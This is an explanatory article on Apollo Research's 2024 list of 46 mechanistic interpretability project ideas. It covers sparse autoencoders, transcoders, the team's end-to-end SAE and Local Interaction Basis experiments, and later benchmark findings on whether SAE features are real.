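# Apollo Research's 2024 list of 45+ mechanistic interpretability project ideas

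## What the list contains and how to read it

*A List of 45+ Mech Interp Project Ideas* is a catalogue of research proposals from the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London. Lee Sharkey posted it on the AI Alignment Forum on 18 July 2024. "Mech interp" is short for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained neural network. Each proposal is labelled with the first name of whoever thought of it. The five contributors are Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Nicholas (Nix) Goldowsky-Dill and Stefan Heimersheim.

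Apollo Research gave two reasons for publishing the list. First, the team had more ideas than it could pursue after brainstorming what to do next. It had recently finished two projects, which it announced in May 2024 according to GreaterWrong's index page *Apollo Research (org)*. Second, newcomers had been using Neel Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which was over a year and a half old. It had helped people enter the field but didn't cover sparse autoencoders, a method that appears throughout Apollo's list. Nanda agreed in the comments that his list no longer represented the frontier of the field.

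### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Readers need a lot of technical vocabulary to follow the entries. A neural network processes its input in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called its *activations*. This list can be treated as a vector in a space with one dimension per number. GPT-2 small is an old language model that researchers like because it is small enough to study closely. Its main vector at each layer has 768 dimensions.

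Reading a network one neuron at a time works badly because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Researchers therefore look for *features*. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes these as directions in activation space that people take to be the basic units of a network's computation. In this view, an activation vector is a sum of such directions, for example a large amount of "written in French" plus a little of "mentions a dog".

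If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, 768 dimensions could hold at most 768 features. *Superposition* is the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which works because few features are present on any one input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks but warned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones.

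*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), are stored in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. If $h$ is 1, only the first feature is present. If $h$ is −1, only the second is. If $h$ is 0, the natural guess is that neither is present, which is wrong only when both are present. When each feature is present independently on 1% of inputs, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. In general, if each feature has probability $p$, this readout explains a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 99% here. The readout has to be nonlinear, because the best linear readout of $h$ explains only half the variance, however rare the features are.

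In a real network nobody knows the feature directions in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small two-layer network that tries to learn them from the activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector $a$ into a long list of coefficients, most of them zero and none negative. Its decoder multiplies each coefficient by a direction from a learned dictionary and adds up the results. The dictionary is much larger than the space: Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 entries for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. The standard training loss has two terms,

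$$L = \lVert a - \mathrm{SAE}(a)\rVert_2^2 + \phi\,\lVert \mathrm{Enc}(a)\rVert_1 ,$$

where the first is the squared error of the reconstruction and the second is the sum of the coefficients, multiplied by a constant $\phi$ that sets how much sparsity matters.

Suppose the activation vector is (1.2, 2.2, 0.9) and the dictionary holds five directions: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Two units of the fourth direction plus one unit of the fifth give (1.2, 2.2, 0.8). The third coordinate is off by 0.1, so the squared error is 0.01. With $\phi = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and the loss is 0.31. The first three directions can reconstruct the vector exactly, but their coefficients sum to 4.3, so the loss would be 0.43. Minimizing the loss therefore leads to the slightly inexact reconstruction with two active features rather than the exact one with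 three.

The penalty makes SAEs that use it understate how strongly features are present. Cutting the coefficient on the fourth direction from 2 to 1.95, for example, lowers the loss to 0.3075 even though the reconstruction gets worse. Shi and colleagues describe several later designs that try to fix this. Each choice of penalty also amounts to an assumption about how feature strengths are distributed (the standard one assumes a Laplace distribution). In one of his entries in the list, Bushnaq suggests working out what distribution to expect and deriving a better penalty from it.

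A *transcoder* has the same architecture and a different target. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, each layer contains a block of neurons called an MLP. The transcoder reads what goes into the MLP and learns to predict what comes out. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it with

$$L = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1\,\lVert z(x)\rVert_1 ,$$

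where $z(x)$ is the list of coefficients. An SAE describes a state of the network, while a transcoder imitates a step of its computation.

This matters for tracing circuits, which are chains of features that together produce some behaviour. With transcoders, an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is the earlier feature's current strength times a fixed number, the dot product of the direction it writes and the direction the later one reads. That number is the same for every input, so a researcher can compute it once from the weights. With SAEs, the path runs through the MLP's own neurons, and the connection changes from input to input. However, Shi and colleagues explain that the fixed number is a property of the transcoder and describes the original network only as far as the transcoder imitates it well.

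*Sparse dictionary learning* is the name for the whole family of methods. The list uses "feature" both for whatever the network really computes with and for whatever an SAE finds. Shi and colleagues call the SAE's entries "latents" because it hasn't yet been shown that they match the network's own features. In a review co-written by four of the list's five contributors, Sharkey and colleagues concede that there is still no satisfying formal definition of a feature. The list includes an entry by Sharkey on what a feature is and what terms people should use.

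### Forty-six entries from five people

The title gives the number of ideas as "45+", and the list has 46 entries under seven headings, based on a count of the name tags. The table splits the first heading in two, as the list does. One transcoder entry has two names, so the columns for the five people add up to 47.

| Heading | Entries | Sharkey | Bushnaq | Goldowsky-Dill | Braun | Heimersheim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
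| Sparse dictionary learning: transcoders | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | – | – |
| Sparse dictionary learning: other | 18 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Applied interpretability | 9 | 7 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| Intrinsically interpretable models | 3 | 3 | – | – | – | – |
| Finding features by other means | 1 | – | 1 | – | – | – |
| Theoretical foundations | 6 | – | 6 | – | – | – |
| Meta-research and philosophy | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
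| Engineering | 1 | – | – | – | 1 | – |
| Total | 46 | 19 | 14 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Half the list is about sparse dictionary learning, which the contributors approached in quite different ways. The transcoder paper by Dunefsky and colleagues was a month old when Goldowsky-Dill proposed training and releasing good transcoders for others to use, building software to trace paths through them, and running them on random inputs to see what turned up. He also wanted to know how much of each trace passes through "error terms", the part of the computation that the transcoder fails to capture. He and Sharkey asked whether networks spread single features across several layers.

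Braun's entries are about training and measurement. He suggests studying how much it matters to shuffle activations before training on them. This is relevant to end-to-end SAEs (trained to preserve the whole network's output), which can't shuffle because they have to process passages in order. He also suggests a public site where anyone could upload an SAE or transcoder and have it scored. In his engineering entry, he proposes a better version of TinyStories, a set of simple stories for training very small language models, because he found the existing one formulaic.

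Bushnaq wrote all six theoretical entries. Three belong to singular learning theory, a mathematical account of why some trained networks generalise. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient, measures how many parameters matter near a solution. Estimating it directly takes a lot of compute, so he suggests computing a lower bound from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which takes less. A large bound for a language model would mean that few of its parameters can change without effect. A small bound would leave open the possibility that many can, and that this freedom could be used to break the model into more interpretable parts. The other three entries concern superposition, including whether one can work out how sparse a language model's features should be without assuming that SAEs have found the right ones.

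Sharkey supplied the most entries and covered the widest range of topics. Seven of the nine applied entries are his, on speech models, video, a network with a deliberately planted backdoor, and Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. The most ambitious is to put an SAE after every nonlinearity of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, and label every feature and every connection between features to produce a full description of how the network works. He also contributed all three entries on building networks that are easier to interpret, and one proposing short reviews that connect mechanistic interpretability to neuroscience and the philosophy of science.

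Two of Heimersheim's three entries are essentially about whether the features are real. When two sets of directions both reconstruct the activations, the question is whether the network's weights can show which set the network uses and which is made up. If they can't, an SAE might be describing the dataset rather than the model. His third entry is to understand a tiny language model from first layer to last. Bushnaq proposes a similar project with a concrete test, which is to write Python code for every rule one can find in the weights and compare the code's performance with the model's.

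Three people wrote separate entries on feature splitting, in which one feature often breaks up into several narrower ones when researchers enlarge an SAE's dictionary. Goldowsky-Dill wanted toy models of two possible explanations, that the SAE is chopping a continuous quantity into pieces or that the network really has a cluster of closely related features. Heimersheim asked whether the narrow features are genuine or are composites of simpler ones. Sharkey asked whether the splits follow a pattern, for example whether the same shift in direction produces the "topology" versions of both a maths feature and a physics feature. None of the entries refers to the others, but all bear on whether the dictionary size, which the researcher picks, determines what counts as a feature.

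### What the list can be evidence for

The name tags record who had each idea, not who supported it. Apollo Research noted that not every member endorsed every project as a high priority, though usually more than one person supported each and often most of the team did. The list doesn't show how much support each entry had, so Sharkey's 19 entries are not 19 team priorities. Even the person named may doubt the idea. Bushnaq's one entry on finding features by other means proposes optimising directions for how easily people can interpret them, but he says there that he doubts this is a good thing to aim for, and he included it in case he was wrong.

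The counts are rough too, because the entries differ in size. The one on Whisper, a speech recognition model, is a single line, while the AlexNet entry specifies the shapes of the weight tensors. Bushnaq's entry on the geometry of SAE features contains four separate questions, and Sharkey's on reviews suggests six possible titles. Counting questions instead of entries would give a much larger number than 46 and perhaps a different balance between headings. The team said it put little weight on the headings. It is safe to conclude that sparse dictionary learning dominated the team's thinking in July 2024, but the counts are too rough to show that applied work, with nine entries, mattered three times as much to the team as intrinsic interpretability, with three.

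The entries are not ranked, and the team did not say which projects it planned to pursue itself or what it had learned from its two finished projects. A few entries mention earlier experiments in passing, usually to justify a suggestion, but readers have to compare those remarks with the papers to draw any broader lesson. The list is also a poor guide to the team's later work. None of the 46 entries proposes parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations, and GreaterWrong dates the team's post on that method to January 2025.

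## The team's earlier experiments and the ideas they led to

The list mentions two finished Apollo Research projects, which produced three papers. One paper introduces end-to-end SAEs. The other two cover the Local Interaction Basis (LIB), a way of rotating and rescaling a network's activations, and the theory behind it. Both projects started from the view that an activation's size is a poor guide to how much it matters for the network's output. About a dozen entries in the list continue this work, though the connection usually has to be inferred from what they propose.

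### Training SAEs on the network's output

A standard SAE learns by minimising squared reconstruction error. Suppose the later layers of a network respond ten times as strongly to direction A as to direction B. An error of 0.1 along A then changes the output as much as an error of 1 along B, but the squared error along B is 100 times as large. The SAE will therefore devote dictionary entries to B.

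Braun and colleagues found a real example of this at layer 10 of GPT-2 small. A standard SAE had a cluster of 593 features that pointed partly away from the direction in which the activations vary most, while an SAE trained on the network's output had only two features in that cluster. The researchers then replaced the activations along this direction with values from other texts, at every position except the first. The model's predictions hardly changed, and this replacement affected them less than the same replacement along any of the other top 30 directions.

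The paper compares three kinds of SAE. The *local* SAE is the standard one. The *end-to-end* SAE has no reconstruction term. Its output replaces the original activations, the rest of the network runs on that output with frozen weights, and the loss compares the resulting prediction $\hat{y}$ with the original prediction $y$:

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\lVert \mathrm{Enc}(a)\rVert_1 .$$

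KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they match. The *downstream* SAE has the same loss plus a term that keeps the activations at later layers close to the originals:

$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}} = L_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $l$ is the SAE's layer, $L$ is the number of layers and $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. There is still no penalty for errors at layer $l$ itself, so the SAE can leave out whatever the later layers ignore.

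The main comparison uses three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that worsen the model's predictions by similar amounts. The unmodified model has a loss of 3.139.

| SAE | Active features per token | Dictionary entries in use | Rise in loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 4 h 45 min |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 11 h 20 min |
| Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 11 h 24 min |

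The local SAE needs about two and a half times as many active features as the end-to-end SAE to explain the same amount of performance. Braun and colleagues tried giving the local SAE a dictionary two-thirds larger, or twice the training data, but neither helped noticeably. They got similar results at layers 2 and 10.

Choosing features for their effect on the output didn't seem to make them harder to understand. The researchers had one language model explain about 200 features from each SAE and another predict the features' activations from the explanations. They found no difference between local and downstream SAEs with similar numbers of active features. The local SAE seemed to split features more finely. It had separate features for "led by", "stop by" and "killed by", while the downstream SAE had features for "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts.

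However, training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, and the purely end-to-end SAE had two bigger problems. Training it with a different random seed gave quite different features. It also made the activations at every later layer much further from the originals, even though the final predictions were about as good. This is partly because its output vectors were shorter. At layer 6, they were on average 31% as long as the originals, compared with 92% for the local SAE. The network could largely make up the difference because it rescales each vector before the next block reads it.

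Braun and colleagues raised a related objection themselves, that once researchers train an SAE to preserve the network's performance, preserved performance may stop being a good sign that the SAE's features are right. They replied that interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for it directly. The seed result weakens this reply, because if several quite different dictionaries all preserve the output, preserving it can't be enough to show which features the network uses.

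The downstream term fixed most of these problems. Different seeds gave similar features, and the errors at later layers were close to the local SAE's. The downstream SAE was somewhat less efficient than the end-to-end SAE. With roughly 40 active features, it raised the loss by 0.124, compared with 0.099 for the end-to-end SAE and 0.228 for the local SAE.

Two of Braun's entries in the list aim to make this kind of training more efficient. End-to-end training can't use shuffling, and one entry is about whether larger batches and a higher learning rate would make up for that. One commenter on Apollo Research's post expected unshuffled training to reach the same result eventually, but much less efficiently.

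In the entry on initialisation, Braun asks how much end-to-end training is still necessary when starting from a local SAE. Many downstream features in the paper resemble local ones, which is some reason to think less training would be needed. But another group pointed in very different directions, so a local SAE would provide only part of the dictionary.

### A sparsity penalty based on attribution

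Bushnaq's entry on sparsity penalties points out a mismatch in the end-to-end loss. One term measures the effect on the network's output, while the sparsity term still measures the size of activations in the middle of the network. He suggests penalising *attributions* instead. An attribution estimates how much a feature contributes to some later quantity $Q$:

$$\mathrm{attr}_i = a_i\, d_i \cdot \nabla_x Q ,$$

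where $a_i$ is the feature's activation, $d_i$ is its dictionary direction and $\nabla_x Q$ is the gradient of $Q$ with respect to the layer's activations. Researchers writing in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, used this formula to find which features lead a model to say that Michael Jordan plays basketball rather than golf.

For example, if a feature has an activation of 2.0 and a gradient of 0.01 along its direction, its activation penalty is 2.0 and its attribution penalty is 0.02, leaving out the constant $\phi$. A feature with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 1 has a penalty of 0.5 under both. The nearly irrelevant feature therefore gets four times the activation penalty of the important one, but only 1/25 of its attribution penalty.

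This matters most for features that are often present but rarely used. An end-to-end SAE tends to leave them out, because it would be penalized for them whenever they are present, but they would help on only a few inputs. With an attribution penalty, it would be penalized mainly on the inputs where the network uses them.

Anthropic had already proposed an attribution penalty, with the language model's own loss as $Q$. Bushnaq suspected this was the wrong choice, because the gradient of the loss goes to zero as the model's predictions approach the optimum. Suppose a feature raises only the score of the correct next word. The gradient of the loss with respect to that score is −0.5 if the model gives the word a probability of 50%, and −0.001 if it gives it 99.9%. The feature would look 500 times less important in the second case, even if it raised the score by the same amount in both.

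He proposed averaging the squared attributions to all of the network's output scores instead. This takes a lot of compute, because GPT-2 small has about 50,000 scores and each needs its own gradient. A trick called *stochastic sources* avoids this by giving each score a random sign, adding the scores up and computing one gradient for the total. If a feature's attributions to two scores are 3 and 4, their squares add up to 25. With random signs, the square of their total is either 49 or 1, and these average 25. The team found that one set of random signs was enough in experiments on the toy model of superposition.

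It's less clear that this would work in a language model. When the team used the same trick to compute LIB, one set of signs was usually enough for sampling over positions in the text, but sampling over the features in a layer gave large errors. Sampling over output scores looks more like sampling over features, although noise may matter less in a training penalty, where it averages out over many steps.

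The team also got better results with $L_p$ penalties for $p$ below 1, which raise each attribution to the power $p$ before adding them up. The team suspected that this is because an attribution is an activation times a gradient. If the gradient grows in proportion to the activation, the attribution grows with the activation's square. Squared penalties discourage sparsity, since the penalty is 2 for two features with activations of 1 but 4 for one feature with an activation of 2. Setting $p$ to 1/2 would cancel the square. The list gives no numbers for these experiments.

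### Degeneracy and the bet against superposition

The LIB project approached the problem of importance through the network's parameters. Many settings of the parameters compute the same function. For example, you can double all the weights into a ReLU neuron (one that outputs zero for negative inputs) and halve all the weights out of it without changing the function. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) call this freedom *degeneracy* and argue that it hides the structure researchers are looking for.

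They measure it with the local learning coefficient from singular learning theory:

$$\hat{\lambda} = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\; \epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon) ,$$

where $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. Imagine a model with three parameters whose loss is $w_1^2$. Only $w_1$ has to stay near zero, within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so the volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$ and the coefficient is 1/2. Twice the coefficient gives the number of parameters that effectively matter, which is one out of three.

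If the loss were $w_1^4$ instead, the coefficient would be 1/4, but the Hessian would be zero because it contains only second derivatives. This is why the Hessian in Bushnaq's list entry gives only a lower bound on the coefficient. Bushnaq also asks in the entry how much the next term of the Taylor series would improve the bound.

The ordinary training loss has two drawbacks here. Different functions can have the same average loss, and the coefficient is well defined only at a minimum, which real networks often haven't reached. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore define a *behavioral loss*, the average squared difference between the outputs of a modified network and those of the original:

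$$L_B(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta^*}(x)\rVert^2 .$$

This is zero at the original parameters $\theta^*$ by construction. Its coefficient is at least as high as the ordinary one, because keeping every output the same is stricter than keeping the same average loss. In another entry, Bushnaq asks how much higher the coefficient is in practice and whether it also predicts how well a network generalises.

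According to singular learning theory, training favours parameter settings with more degeneracy, which generalise better. The theory paper identifies three sources of degeneracy: activations that are linear combinations of each other, gradients that are linear combinations of each other, and neurons that fire on exactly the same inputs. LIB removes degeneracy in activations and gradients, and the team hoped this would make the remaining features easier to interpret.

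LIB uses at most as many features as a layer has dimensions, so it can't represent superposition. In its post announcing the papers, Apollo Research said the team wanted to start with the simplest version of the theory and to make a bet that didn't depend on the same assumptions as other work in the field. This was a reasonable way to spread risk when most researchers were betting on SAEs, but it meant LIB might not work if superposition was real.

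### How LIB works and where it failed

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) compute the new basis with two rotations, working backwards from the last layer. The first rotation is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. They drop directions with almost no variance and rescale the rest to have equal variance. They then collect the gradients of the next layer's features with respect to these directions, over many inputs, and rotate again to line up with the main patterns in those gradients. Finally, they drop directions that don't affect the next layer, including high-variance ones that PCA alone would keep, and scale the others by how strongly they affect it.

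To measure how strongly feature $j$ in one layer influences feature $i$ in the next, they use *integrated gradients*:

$$A_{ij} = f_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}(\alpha f)\, d\alpha ,$$

where $f$ is the vector of features in the earlier layer and $F_i$ is the function that computes feature $i$ from it. This averages the gradient while scaling $f$ up from zero to its actual value. Suppose $F$ is the product of two features whose values are 2 and 3, so its value is 6. Multiplying each feature by the gradient at the endpoint gives 6 and 6, which add up to twice the right total. Integrated gradients give 3 and 3.

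These attributions become the edges of a graph. In an *edge ablation*, the researchers set feature $j$ to zero when computing feature $i$ but leave it intact when computing everything else. Starting with the weakest edges, they remove as many as they can without hurting performance beyond a set threshold. Fewer remaining edges mean that the network's features interact more sparsely. The researchers use PCA as the baseline.

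LIB always needed fewer edges than PCA on five small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. Keeping 25 edges between each pair of layers left accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. LIB also found a single direction in each layer that separates animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several directions. When the researchers set LIB's direction to its average value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. So the network uses the direction to tell animals from vehicles, although the category explained only 54% of the direction's variance. The networks were also very simple, and only slightly more accurate than logistic regression on the pixels.

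The results on modular addition were mixed. The researchers trained five small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP in only three. In the middle layer, LIB kept 3 irrelevant directions across the five models and PCA kept 14, but LIB's features were not clearly easier to interpret. The method for grouping features into modules worked only sometimes, and the cleanest graph in the paper comes from the best of the five models.

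LIB failed on GPT-2 small. The researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the edges in either basis while keeping the rise in loss below 0.1, and LIB's advantage was small and noisy. LIB's top four directions tracked position in the text, but the rest were mostly hard to interpret. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this didn't explain its weaker activations.

LIB did give consistently sparser interactions than PCA in the attention and MLP layers of TinyStories-1M, where the researchers could compute it from more data. They didn't repeat the GPT-2 experiment with more data because they thought the method wouldn't be useful even if they could remove 90% of edges instead of 80%.

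Bushnaq and colleagues speculated that LIB's assumption of no superposition caused the failure. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test this assumption separately from LIB's others. They also hadn't proved that their second rotation gives the sparsest interactions across a whole dataset. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against LIB than against the degeneracy theory.

### What the list kept from LIB

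Several of the project ideas are attempts to keep the useful parts of LIB while allowing superposition. The most direct is Bushnaq's proposal to transform activations into the interaction basis before training an ordinary SAE on them. In the example of directions A and B, the transformation would stretch A ten times as much as B. Errors that affect the output equally would then count equally in the squared error, and the SAE could still learn more features than the activations have dimensions.

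This could use less compute than end-to-end training, at least for someone training many SAEs. LIB took around 24 GPU-hours to compute for GPT-2 small, while end-to-end training at layer 6 added about six and a half hours per SAE. However, LIB applies the same transformation to every input, so unlike end-to-end training, it can't adjust for a direction that matters only in some contexts.

LIB's other aim, sparse interactions between layers, reappears in two entries on transcoders. Bushnaq suggests training transcoders in several layers at once with a penalty on their interactions. Heimersheim asks whether features in adjacent transcoders can at least interact sparsely, since they won't share a basis.

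Bushnaq's entries on computation in superposition are about theory instead. The existing framework describes how networks could compute with true-or-false variables in superposition, and he wants to extend it to real numbers. He also asks whether a network that implements fewer logic gates in superposition has a lower learning coefficient. If it does, singular learning theory could apply to the kind of network that LIB couldn't describe. The work he proposes on bounding the coefficient would test another premise of the project, that large language models have much degeneracy to remove.

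The proposals to understand a tiny language model completely also make sense after LIB, which had worked on an image classifier but much less well on text. Sharkey's version is even smaller than Bushnaq's and Heimersheim's. He suggests working out how a small transformer predicts the second token from the first, then moving on to two tokens. He argues that if researchers can't reverse-engineer this case, they have little hope with harder ones.

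### The lessons Apollo stated

In an update on its first year, Apollo Research (2024) said that the LIB team had tried to scale up to large models before it was certain enough about toy models. Apollo also thought the project's scope might have been too wide, because the team was developing a new framework and a new technique from scratch in about nine months. This made the parts hard to check separately, so the team took longer than expected to learn whether the whole project worked. Apollo still thought ambitious projects were the right approach, but planned to scale down sooner when one proved too hard.

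In the update, Apollo also explains that it didn't share its interpretability work for the first six months because it worried that publishing might speed up AI capabilities. The lack of outside feedback was a bigger drawback than Apollo had expected, but it was still unsure whether the decision had been wrong given what it knew at the time. It expected to be more open in future and to invite feedback earlier.

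None of these lessons appear in the list. The entries on tiny language models fit the lesson about scaling up too early, and publishing 46 ideas for outsiders fits the plan to be more open, but both connections are inferences. The lesson about scope is less evident, since the list includes Sharkey's plan to describe AlexNet in full.

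## What later experiments found about the proposals

Readers answered a few of the list's questions in the comments on Apollo Research's post. Braun had asked whether SAEs learn pairs of features that point in opposite directions. An SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs two features to represent both ends of one direction. The team had seen such pairs in SAEs it trained on artificial Gaussian data. Leo Gao, who had trained SAEs on GPT-4, checked one with about 256,000 features. Only 286 of them (about 0.1%) had another feature with a cosine similarity below −0.9, where −1 means exactly opposite, and 1,314 (about 0.5%) had one below −0.7. Either GPT-4 rarely uses both ends of a direction, or the SAE represents the two ends with features that aren't close to opposite.

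Gao also answered a question about initialisation, writing that starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder helps a lot because far fewer dictionary entries end up "dead" (never active).

Gao and Braun disagreed about how much shuffling improves efficiency. Braun noted that Gao had used batches of 131,072 tokens from passages of 64 tokens, so even an unshuffled batch would contain 2,048 different passages. Braun would have been very surprised if this was much less efficient than shuffling. Gao was 80% confident that it was substantially less efficient. He argued that tokens from one passage partly repeat each other, so an unshuffled batch acts like a smaller shuffled one but uses just as much compute. Braun conceded that he might have underestimated this overlap, and that the problem could get worse as models grow. Neither gave figures from a direct comparison.

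Another commenter had already trained SAEs on every layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier that Sharkey named as an alternative to AlexNet, and found interpretable features even in the last layer. This is a start on Sharkey's plan to describe such a network in full.

### Public benchmarks

Braun thought Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, would be a good host for a public benchmark, and it now hosts the results of *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). *SAEBench* scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight metrics, mainly using Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Researchers had mostly judged new designs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, but this was a poor predictor of scores on the other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together in nested dictionaries, reconstructed activations slightly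 less well but did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual sparsity levels.

One of those five is a measure of *feature absorption*. For example, an SAE's feature for words that start with S might be active on 95% of such words but fail on an arbitrary 5%, because narrower features for those words encode the first letter instead. Absorption got worse as dictionaries grew, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. So a larger dictionary can damage broad features as well as add narrow ones.

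Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the benchmark's metrics, which he had helped to build, and advises researchers to stop using two of them. One, spurious correlation removal, tests whether deleting a few features removes a bias from a classifier, such as a link between profession and gender. On artificial data with known features, an SAE that Chanin built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 SAEs he trained. On the other metric, targeted probe perturbation, scores often fell as training went on. Matryoshka SAEs had scored best on both, so the case for them now depends on the other three metrics.

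Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, each with three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measure reconstruction. The benchmark can separate very different designs, but someone who runs it once on similar SAEs will pick a winner mostly by luck. This matters because most progress on SAEs comes from small changes.

### How much end-to-end training is enough

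Braun had also asked how much end-to-end training an SAE needs if it starts from ordinary training. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) found that about 5% of the training tokens is usually enough. He trained some SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 500 million tokens with a loss that combined KL divergence and reconstruction error. He trained others on reconstruction error alone and switched to the combined loss for the last 25 million tokens. With 40, 80 or 160 active features per token, the second method preserved the model's predictions at least as well as the first and took about half the time. With 20 active features, it did worse and hadn't finished converging.

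Karvonen's loss includes a penalty for errors at the SAE's own layer, which Braun and colleagues had deliberately left out. Karvonen therefore answered Braun's question for a hybrid of the two methods. An SAE trained without that penalty might need more than a short finetune.

The two kinds of training also seem to produce different features. The SAEs with full end-to-end training scored notably lower on several SAEBench metrics. One of these, RAVEL, tests whether researchers can change one fact in a model, such as which country Paris is in, without changing the language people speak there. Shuffling can't explain the gap, since all the SAEs in this comparison were trained on the same unshuffled data. Karvonen suggests that the end-to-end features might be closer to what the model computes but harder to interpret with current metrics. They may also just be worse, and the benchmark can't distinguish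 between these explanations.

He ran one test relevant to the disagreement between Braun and Gao. Finetuning with batches of 32 passages gave about the same SAEBench scores as finetuning with batches of 2. Small, correlated batches therefore seem to do little harm in a short finetune, but full training could be different.

### Whether SAEs find the network's own features

Heimersheim and Sharkey had both asked what happens when features split. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, including Sharkey, tested this most directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They asked whether a large enough SAE would find a complete list of features that can't be broken down further.

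One experiment tested the completeness of SAEs by adding features from larger SAEs to smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. Adding a feature similar to one the smaller SAE already had usually made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice. Adding a feature with no close match tended to improve it. In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768, including one for "make sure". The smaller SAE was therefore missing some information entirely.

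The other test examined whether features are *atomic*. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features and activate two for a blue square. A large SAE can use nine, one for each combination, and activate only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-feature solution even though "blue square" is not a basic unit. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a *meta-SAE* on the 49,152 dictionary directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four for each direction. It broke down the direction for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others.

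The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also closely resembled features from ordinary SAEs of similar size. This is good evidence that many narrow features are composites, as Heimersheim suspected. But almost half the variance is unexplained, and the network might still use a direction as a unit even if it can be written as a sum. Goldowsky-Dill's proposal to build toy models of splitting would help, because researchers know which units a toy model uses.

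Heimersheim had also asked whether features belong to the model or only to the dataset. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Like Braun and colleagues, they scored each feature by how well a language model's explanation predicted where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. When they fed the trained model random noise in place of each word, scores dropped to near chance.

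Features from a random network can get high interpretability scores because text is already sparse. Most words are rare, and random weights still map each word to its own direction, so an SAE can find a feature for a word even though the network has learned nothing. In later layers, features from trained models covered a wider range of words, while features from random networks stayed tied to one word or a few. So some SAE features do reflect learning, but a high interpretability score isn't enough to identify them.

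Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from a random start. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. The loosest restriction requires only a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, so up to 36% of a direction's squared length can still come from training.

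They also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, recovered 43%. If real features vary as much in frequency, an SAE could score well on reconstruction while missing most of the rare ones.

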